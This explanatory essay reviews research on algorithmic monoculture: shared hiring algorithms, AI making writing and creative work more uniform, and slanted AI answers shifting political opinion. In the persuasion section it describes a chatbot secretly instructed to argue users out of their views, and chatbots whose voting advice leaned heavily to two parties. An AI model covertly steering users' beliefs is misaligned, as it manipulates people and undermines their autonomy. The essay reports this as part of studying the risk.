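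Losing half the value would be a disaster in most industries, though Kleinberg and colleagues call this bound reassuring. The bound also rests on assumptions that can fail, namely that each source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and that no hire does more harm than good. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for harmful hires, they can construct cases in which a shared algorithm turns an overall gain into an overall loss. And a firm with no alternative to the dominant vendor's product can't escape a bad arrangement by choosing better advice.

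### Many employers and many applicants

Separate assessments of applicants help a little when there are two firms and can help far more when there are hundreds. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a large market with more applicants than jobs. All firms want the best applicants but see only a rough score for each, while applicants differ in which firms they prefer. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff, which settles at the level that fills all the jobs.

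If the firms score people independently, an applicant needs to clear the bar only once, so only their best score matters. With many firms, even a weak applicant will get some lucky scores, but a strong applicant's luckiest score will almost always be higher. The firms therefore end up hiring almost exactly the best people, although none of them can judge applicants well. If the firms share an algorithm, each applicant gets only one score, and some good people miss out through bad luck. This result requires very large errors to be rare. According to a later paper by Peng and Garg, if large errors are common enough, independent scoring by many firms amounts to hiring at random.

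Applicants, however, do better on average under the shared algorithm. Anyone whose score is high enough for one firm gets offers from all of them and can take the job they like most. With independent scores, people get offers from some firms but not others, and often settle for a lower choice. But Peng and Garg point out that some applicants are both more likely to get their favourite job under the shared algorithm and more likely to get no job at all. Which system they should prefer depends on how much they fear unemployment.

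Kim, Garg and colleagues tested these predictions by having 20 language models rate real résumés. In their simulated market, applicants got the jobs they liked best when all firms used one model. This was also the worst arrangement for the firms among those that used language models, as the theory predicts. But firms did best when they used the newest models from several companies, even though these models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, because their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

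The shared model also reduced the advantage of applying everywhere. When firms ranked people at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who sent one. When all firms used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. This is good for people who don't have time to apply widely.

### People shut out everywhere

Average error rates do not show whether the errors fall on the same people each time. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two are left with no company to choose. If the rejected pairs have no candidate in common, every candidate still has at least two companies to choose from. The error rate is 20% in both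 cases.

Outcome homogenization occurs when the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 20% of people, and their failures are independent, 4% of people should be failed by both. If 12% are actually failed by both, the ratio is 3.

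The researchers tested whether shared training data raises this ratio by training some models on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records. Error rates were nearly identical in the two groups, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference. In US census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1, so a check for racial bias would not have detected it either. These models predicted different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about employers who all judge the same résumé.

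The results for shared foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues expected sharing to make outcomes more alike, but in tasks with photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch were the most likely to fail the same people. The researchers suspect that these models learned quirks of the photo collection that the foundation model's much broader training helped to avoid. In language tasks, outcomes were most alike when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. Yet a method that changed less than 0.1% of the model's parameters produced outcomes about as varied as retraining all of them did. Knowing that two companies build on the same model is therefore not enough to predict that they will reject the same people.

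Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems already in use, including three services for recognizing spoken digits. The services got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings in one collection wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on the same recording 2.7% of the time, but this happened 12.9% of the time. Some of these recordings may simply have been hard to understand, and the comparison with independent errors can't rule that out. Toups and colleagues also found that dermatologists' successes and failures in diagnosing skin conditions coincided even more than models' did, so the pattern isn't unique to AI.

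The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have made the best-known moral objection to basing many decisions on the same model. If one employer rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason, the applicant loses little, because the next employer will probably have different reasons. If thousands of employers use the same system, they will all reject the applicant for the same arbitrary reason. This can happen even if the system treats every protected group fairly, since the people it misjudges need not belong to any particular group.

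The worry is realistic in hiring, where many employers use the same software. Bommasani and colleagues note that by 2021 more than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor, HireVue. The writer Cathy O'Neil describes Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs and eventually learned that all the employers used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

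In another simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed their top-ranked quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank people, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, and the simulation did not limit how many firms could interview the same person.

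### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that interviews are the wrong thing to count. (Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the two firms.) An interview is usually of little use to someone who doesn't get the job, and a company that has hired its favourite candidate has no job left for the next one. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. In Peng and Garg's model, too, the number of people left without a job doesn't depend on how many algorithms the employers use.

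Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one after the other. With one algorithm there are six possible rankings, and C is left jobless in the two that put C last. With two algorithms there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C is left jobless in 12 of them:

- In six pairs, the first firm ranks A top and the second prefers B to C.
- In the other six, the first firm ranks B top and the second prefers A to C.

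Two in six and 12 in 36 are both a third. The example treats all rankings as equally likely, so by symmetry each candidate has the same chance. It shows that sharing an algorithm doesn't have to leave more people jobless, but it can't show which people a real algorithm would leave out.

Whether a group is more likely to be shut out by a shared algorithm or by a mixture depends on how the algorithms are biased. A shared one may be riskier because ninety algorithms seem far less likely to all be biased against the same group than one is. But Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can miss out without coming last. Someone whom every algorithm ranks second will be jobless if each firm hires a different favourite. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group will be shut out. If no algorithm does this, a shared one can't shut out a whole group,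 but a mixture still could.

Another worry is that a shared algorithm will leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. They also show that the same person can be left out repeatedly even when firms use different algorithms. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, the other ranks them C, B, A, and each hires only its first choice. B is left out, and if both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again.

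When many employers screen applicants with the same algorithm, all of them may reject the same person year after year. An algorithm that scores a speech impediment as a lack of confidence will probably do so again next year, and better qualifications may not make up for it. If employers judged independently, that applicant would have a fair chance of finding one who judged differently. Someone else would then go without a job, so the total number of unemployed people would be the same, but ten years of unemployment for one person is worse than one year for each of ten people.

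In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues define algorithmic pluralism as a state in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. Following the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, they call a decision that controls access to later opportunities a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. They also consider a bottleneck's legitimacy, meaning how well justified it is, but think severe bottlenecks should often be relaxed even if they are legitimate.

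Their example is a society that gives the best food, housing and status only to warriors, whom it selects by a test at sixteen. Even if the test were perfectly fair, a gifted craftsman would still have no way to live well. Hedden and Raghavan's arithmetic concerns how many people fail, so it doesn't answer this complaint about how many ways there are to succeed. By this standard, employers would also do little good by buying from rival vendors whose models all select for the same qualities.

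### What one view leaves out

Hedden and Raghavan concede that independent algorithms together contain more information than any one of them, so a mixture can choose better people than a single algorithm of the same quality.

Hedden and Raghavan also accept that a shared algorithm may explore too little. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it, and nobody will find out how good that person is. Their model of this problem has two options of unknown quality and people who always choose whichever has done better so far. If everyone shares the same information, early bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. If they are split into separate groups, some groups will probably keep using it. Given enough time, the separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. In practice, many platforms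 reduce the problem by deliberately showing some less promising results.

Hiring forces some exploration anyway, because firms can't all employ the same person. Still, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms chose better people than a single ordinary one and left less doubt about who the best people were.

Hedden and Raghavan propose combining the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, the combined algorithm chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm was further behind. The combined algorithm did best because it used all the available information for every decision, whereas firms with separate algorithms each used only their own.

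They admit that such a system may be impractical. To replace the judgment of hiring managers at many firms, it would need to collect all their opinions, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Correlated errors also limit the benefit, because averaging removes only the error that the algorithms don't share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging any number of them is worth at most 2.5 independent algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the same correlation also weakens the case for keeping the algorithms separate.

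### When sameness harms, when it is neutral and when it helps

The argument from a fixed number of jobs also applies to university places and, more loosely, to loans, but not to cases where accepting one person takes nothing from another. In those cases, using the same model can shut more people out. Suppose five payment companies each wrongly refuse 1% of honest customers. If they all use the same model, 10,000 of every million honest customers can't open an account with any of them. If their errors are independent, practically everyone can open an account with at least one.

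But the same independence helps dishonest customers. If each company fails to spot 10% of fraudsters, a fraudster who tries all five will get an account 41% of the time when the errors are independent, but only 10% of the time when the companies share a model. Sharing a model therefore harms people it wrongly rejects and protects against people it rightly rejects. Whether it does more harm than good depends on which mistake is worse. Wrongful refusal is probably worse for medical treatment or a basic bank account, while wrongful approval is worse for access to dangerous chemicals.

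Sameness is also harmful when losses are worse if they happen together, as they are for the bank with its houses, buyers who all depend on one supplier, or investors who all follow the same trading signal. It is neutral when nobody bears the total and no user's choice affects another's. If a million people ask how to get wine out of a carpet, it doesn't matter to any of them that the others got the same good answer. Sameness helps when like cases should be treated alike, as when two people with the same income ask what tax they owe. A shared system can also be easier to audit for discrimination, and a correction to it reaches everyone at once.

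Even when similar choices do harm, they may become more varied if the popular options become less attractive. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a freight market in which language models act for the shippers. The models' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether they stayed that way depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded, not on which models took part.

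Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to have a similar effect in drug discovery, because companies with the same algorithm gain nothing by all pursuing the same compound. That is plausible while people make the final choice, but it may be less so once models do. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* also reports an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which human players made more varied choices when the game rewarded them for differing, while language models kept making similar choices.

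## Is AI making what people write and create more alike?

People who say that AI is making writing more alike may mean that texts resemble each other more after an assistant edits them, that people who use AI produce less varied work as a group than people who don't, or that a whole culture is becoming less varied. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for another. Similar answers from assistants don't settle any of them, because people reject suggestions, rewrite them and add their own ideas.

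### What editing does to a text

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, is the largest study, covering more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. In one part of it, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, all dating from before ChatGPT. The models were given neutral requests, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar.

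The researchers gave every text a complexity score, which averages five features. Four concern vocabulary, such as how many words appear only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. The paper reports that rewriting reduced the variance in scores between texts by a statistically significant 21 to 50%. Across the twelve combinations of model, request and type of text in the main results, variance fell in eleven, significantly in ten, and the smallest significant fall was nearer 18%. Variance rose by 23% in the other combination, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

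Editing usually makes texts more uniform in their complexity scores, but this is a narrow measure. Two stories can have the same score without sharing a plot or any unusual words.

Rewriting also removed clues about the author. The researchers used texts by people whose age, politics, personality or values were on record, including speeches in the US Congress, students' essays and Facebook posts. They trained classifiers to guess these traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to the rewritten ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for guessing a speaker's party fell from 0.66 to 0.59. Random guessing would have scored 0.49, so the classifiers lost about two-fifths of their advantage over chance. They lost most of it when guessing age. The classifiers also became more likely to mistake authors for people who were older, male or Democrats.

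Some of these clues may have changed rather than disappeared. The classifiers had learned only from unedited text, and one trained on edited text might do better. The study also lists links between word use and personality that were no longer statistically significant after rewriting, but some had barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055. Losing these clues would hinder a clinician who looks for signs of depression in a patient's writing, but the loss is not always bad, since it would also hinder an employer who wants to profile applicants.

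Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models changed style and kept the meaning, because 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. Abdulhai, White and colleagues disagree in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). They had three newer models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. An expert had commented on each draft and the students had revised their own work, so the researchers could compare the students' revisions with the models'. The students' changes were small and moved their essays in many different directions, while the models' larger changes moved the essays in the same direction, into a region of the embedding space where no student's essay had been.

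This happened even when the models had instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. In Claude Haiku's version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and America was still not ready. That swap would probably barely change the embedding, since nearly all the words are the same. High similarity scores are therefore weak evidence that an edit has preserved an argument.

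### What people produce with an assistant

Those experiments took the writer out of the process. In real use, people decide how much help to ask for and what to do with it.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment that left these decisions to the writer. In the experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas.

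Stories by writers who could ask an AI for five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. Usefulness covered qualities such as suiting the audience and having the potential to become a publishable book. The benefit went mainly to writers who had done badly on a short creativity test, and it brought them level with those who had done well, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

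The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to its group's average was 0.87 points higher when writers were offered one AI idea and 0.72 points higher when they were offered five. These differences are small on this scale but larger relative to the scores of people who wrote alone, which spanned only about 8 points. Doshi and Hauser assigned writers to the groups at random, so they can attribute the difference to the AI ideas. They compare the result to a social dilemma, in which every writer does better by accepting help but readers end up with a narrower choice.

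Each rater saw only six stories, however, so the ratings could hardly reflect how similar the whole collection was. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, later experiments with caption contests and collaborative storytelling also found that individual work improved while overall variety fell. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extended the original experiment with plots from ten different AI personas and found that they could reduce this loss of variety.

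De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 estimates from 19 studies of this kind. On average, work that people made with AI was more alike than work made without it, and publication bias didn't explain the result. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the non-AI group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

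Many stories can share a plot even when the average similarity between stories rises only slightly. Suppose each person who uses an assistant has a 10% chance of taking the plot it suggests most often and otherwise invents one. Two people will both use that plot only 1% of the time, so it will add little to the average similarity between pairs of stories. But among 10,000 stories, about 1,000 will have the same plot. An editor who reads all the submissions would notice this long before a researcher who averages over pairs.

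The effect was stronger when the task limited what people could write about than in open tests of imagination. De Rooij and Biskjaer also suggest that it may persist after people stop using AI. In PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they compare it with fixation, the finding that seeing examples limits what people think of next. But *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of creativity research, says that fixation in one person differs from loss of variety across many people, and that nobody has shown that one mechanism links them.

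AI assistance may also affect what people conclude. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an AI assistant. Among people who had it write much of the text, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral. These heavy users also reported more often that the essay was not in their own voice. But participants chose how heavily to use the assistant, and those with no strong opinion about money may be more inclined to let it write the essay. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the neutrality came from the assistant.

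### Whether writing as a whole has narrowed

Even if AI makes its users' texts more alike, writing as a whole could become more varied for a while. Suppose AI editing cuts the variance of some feature by a quarter and raises its average by one standard deviation. When half of all writers use AI, the total variance will be 12.5% higher than before, because edited and unedited texts have different averages. When everyone uses AI, it will be 25% lower. Researchers have to measure all writing over time to find out whether it has become less varied as a whole.

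Sourati and colleagues did this for 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 arXiv abstracts and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States. The records begin in 2018. They end in November 2024, or a year earlier for Patch. For each month, the researchers calculated how much complexity varied between texts, and then fitted this model:

variance = constant + a × Time + b × ONSET + c × POST

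Time runs from the beginning of the record, so a is the trend that already existed. ONSET is 0 before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 afterwards, so b is any sudden jump at the launch, which a one-off shock would produce. POST is 0 before the launch and then counts the time since, so c is any change in the trend, which a gradual effect of growing use would produce.

| | Trend before the launch | Jump at the launch | Change in trend afterwards |
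|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | None detectable | Falls nearly three times as fast |
| Reddit stories | None detectable | None detectable | Begins to fall |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Begins to fall, barely significant |

The paper's discussion describes both an immediate shock and a sustained effect, and a press summary, Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), repeats this. But the sudden drop appears only in Patch news, and it is hard to see how ChatGPT could have caused it, since few local reporters can have changed how they wrote within weeks. The gradual decline is the finding that all three sources share. (The press summary also says that AI use reduced the complexity of language. In fact the average complexity rose, and what fell was the variation around it.)

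To connect the decline with AI, the researchers used a detector that flags text as machine-written when a language model can predict it very easily. They then ran a Granger test to check whether adding past AI use to past variance improved forecasts of variance. It did for arXiv and Reddit but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used twenty earlier months of both series and so had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. The Patch record is even shorter, so finding no link there doesn't mean that none exists.

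Because the design compares each source only with its own past, it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes in the same period, such as who posts on Reddit or what they post about. The arXiv abstracts come from research on language and computer vision. Much of that research turned to large language models after 2022, so the abstracts could have become more alike because their subjects did. A comparison with similar writers who had no access to AI would be better evidence, but such writers are increasingly hard to find.

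News in other languages also contains more of the words that AI favours. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 half-sentences from news articles in each language and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, while the journalists had used it in 16. Words with that meaning were among the most overused in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek then took the twenty most overused words in each language and counted them in real news from before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose by 15.1% on average, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%.

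The average hides large differences between languages. AI-favoured words became 70.8% more common in German news and 33.2% less common in Persian news, and they declined in eight languages in total. The collection's mix of news sites changes from year to year, which may explain some of this. Juzek makes no strong causal claim and does not conclude that languages are becoming more alike overall. More frequent use of a favoured word doesn't in itself reduce variety, since a vocabulary becomes richer when a rare word becomes slightly less rare. Juzek also mentions a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues, which found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization.

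College application essays provide better evidence about ideas. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements that 372,793 applicants wrote before or after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were more alike, so someone who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that the essays were becoming more diverse. This comparison over time has the same weakness as the study of Reddit and arXiv, but Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which AI use caused the same two changes.

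### Science as a test case

Scientists have used AI for much longer than novelists or applicants have. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. The advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, although more ambitious scientists may still have taken up AI sooner.

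Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning papers into embeddings and calculating how wide an area a sample of them covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than papers that didn't. This compares two kinds of paper rather than science before and after AI, although Hao and colleagues describe the result in their summary as a contraction of the topics that science studies. Papers that used AI made up only 0.75% of the total, so on their own they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by close to 4.63%. The figure is better read as a warning of what could happen if most research came to resemble the research that uses AI today.

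Most of this research used conventional machine learning, such as programs that classify images, and the analysis of generative AI is only preliminary. The cause also seems to differ from the one in the story experiment, since nobody was suggesting the same idea to all these scientists. AI needs data, and Hao and colleagues found that scientists used it most where data was already plentiful. Making chatbots' answers more varied would not change that.

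Chatbots may affect which research succeeds. Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. An earlier analysis had found that people used AI to write or heavily edit 21% of these reviews. The AI-written reviews put less weight on clarity and significance, and their scores were one point higher on average. If many reviewers apply the same assistant's criteria, authors have a reason to write to meet them, even if they never use AI themselves.

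### When convergence is worth having

Some loss of variety benefits readers, as when the worst-written texts improve and the best stay the same. Something like this happened in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where weaker writers' ratings caught up with those of stronger writers. Measuring the variance in complexity doesn't show whether this has happened or every writer has moved towards the middle. To find out, researchers would have to look at the two ends of the range separately and ask whether unusually good or strange work has become rarer.

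Second-language writers have especially good reasons to want AI help. Juzek cites a finding by Kobak and colleagues that AI-favoured words spread more among scientists at universities in non-English-speaking countries. A chemist whose English used to distract reviewers from the research may be glad to sound like everyone else. But Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions made writing from other cultures more Western in style. A writer who asked only for correct English may not have wanted that change.

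It is much less clear whether similar writing means similar thinking. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, fear that it does, or soon will. They argue that assistants favour common phrases, mainstream views and step-by-step reasoning, and that people pick up these habits through repeated use. People who don't use AI could be affected too, because they adapt their tone to the messages they receive. Sourati and colleagues also accept that AI can make communication more efficient and positive. However, much of the evidence they review is about what models write, which is weak evidence of how people think when they are not using one.

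*Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026) opens with the critic Northrop Frye's description of discursive writing as a verbal imitation of thought. On that view, a historian could work out an argument in the archive, let an AI assistant phrase it, and lose only a personal style. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation*, accepts that AI makes knowledge within specialized fields more uniform but considers this only the first stage of a more complex process. A common way of writing might help people borrow ideas from fields whose jargon used to keep them out.

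The evidence on style and ideas seems to conflict. Polishing finished texts mostly changed their style, while the admissions essays became more varied in their words but more alike in their ideas. The difference may depend on when people ask for help. Someone who has already written a story has chosen its plot, but someone who asks what to write about leaves part of that choice to the assistant. Readers may not notice the similarity in ideas. Raters in the study by Moon and colleagues found the post-ChatGPT essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together, because the more varied vocabulary outweighed the greater similarity of the ideas.

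## Can small slants in AI answers shift what a population believes?

Suppose that 30% of voters consult an assistant during a campaign, and that a slight lean in its answers leads 2% of those voters to choose party A instead of party B. The people who switch make up 0.6% of all voters. Each of them takes one vote from B and gives one to A, so the margin between the parties moves by twice that amount:

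2 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

Among ten million voters, 60,000 would switch, enough to overturn a lead of almost 120,000 votes. Yet 98% of the people who consulted the assistant would vote as they would have anyway, and a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any of the answers.

The effect depends on the lean being shared across users, like the part of the error common to all the bank's house valuations. If half the users had an assistant that leaned equally far towards B instead, the margin would not change.

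The 30% may be too high, at least for people who ask directly. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of older people. If 10% of voters ask, the margin moves by 0.4 points. The 2% is harder to estimate, and most of the experiments are relevant to it.

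### Opinions that come with writing help

People can pick up an opinion from an assistant without asking for one. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' own answers to a survey. The survey came straight after the writing, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted. The assistant was also built to take sides, which made it much more slanted than one whose answers would all pass review.

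*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this happens because people stop searching their memories for ideas when suggestions appear at the cursor, and instead judge and elaborate on the ones on the screen. If that is right, an assistant can influence writers without good arguments, just by putting its idea on the page before they have thought of another.

The effect can also reach people who never use the assistant. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which had been written with AI. Writers seemed more opinionated to readers when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after the researchers pointed the distortions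 out. In another test with 8,798 readers, AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted more.

This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that people more often stayed neutral when they let AI write much of an essay about money and happiness. The difference may come from the tasks, since an assistant may sharpen an opinion it is helping someone state but avoid taking a side when it has to answer an open question for them.

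### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Chatbots are very good at changing minds when they are instructed to and the other person stays to listen. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in Science, found that long conversations packed with information shifted political attitudes most. In a later study by some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI systems moved the ratings by about 13 points more than a non-political chat did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

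These results don't show what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

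Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. The arguments also had little effect on the people who did see them. Among people who received one because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of that of the open conversation.

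Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no ballot. Hidden persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) among the people it targeted, who all started neutral or on the other side. A real slant would also reach people who already agreed with it. So if 30% of voters used such an assistant and half of them started neutral or on the other side, the margin would move by 0.3 points, or by 1.1 points at the top of the interval, which is close to the 1.2 in the opening example. The experiment makes a large effect look unlikely but doesn't rule out one that could decide a close election.

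The study also tested a somewhat different kind of slant from one that might arise by accident. Its chatbot had to slip one argument into conversations about something else, whereas an ordinary assistant's slant would be in the answers people had asked for, and perhaps on many subjects at once. But people seldom ask about elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the US midterms, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. At that rate, if each user had 100 conversations during a campaign, at most one in a hundred users would ask for a recommendation.

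### Whether small effects build up

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

A slant in everyday answers would be repeated, however, so its effect would grow as long as new exposure added more than faded. Suppose each month of use adds a shift of size *e*, and a fraction *d* of the accumulated shift fades each month. The total levels off at *e*/*d*, when the amount that fades equals the amount added. If the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded at a steady rate, it lost about 17% a month. At that rate, the total would level off at nearly six times the shift added each month.

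Another result suggests that the effect fades faster. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, but only 0.101 remained three weeks later. At that rate, monthly conversations would build up to only about twice the effect of a single one.

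These multiples are rough, because real shifts in opinion probably fade quickly at first and then more slowly, and a repeated argument may lose its force. The weekly surveys about basic income showed no clear build-up, but only a third of the targeted users had seen the subject mentioned by the end of the fifth week. Nobody has yet tracked users of a slightly slanted assistant over several years.

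### The Dutch voting-advice test

About a week before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority told voters not to ask chatbots how to vote. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat with made-up voter profiles, and compared the results with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established tools that match people's views with the parties' positions. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots had to name the three best-matching parties for each of 1,500 profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), an article for Euronews, instead gives 200 profiles for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for the 15 parties.

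According to the press release *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was above 80%. If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, an adviser that matched every profile to its own party would have named one of these two about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never put the farmers' party BBB or the Christian Democratic CDA first, even when a profile matched the party's views exactly.

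Someone who checked a profile against the party programmes could have caught many of these errors one at a time. Without that check, they could easily have accepted the PVV as an answer for a right-wing voter. Joost van der Burgt, the project's manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the recommendations on each side of the political spectrum had gone to one party, and that a chatbot may pick such a party because it seems a safe choice. The two parties were also forecast to win the most seats. This resembles the way post-training can make a model favour typical answers more strongly.

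The test measured the advice chatbots gave, but not how many people followed it. The authority asked companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but the problem returned before the municipal elections of March 2026. The only figures for its second test come from *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on the blog of the email company Beeble. It reports that five chatbots named a specific local party in less than 1% of their recommendations. Local parties often win a large share of the vote in these elections.

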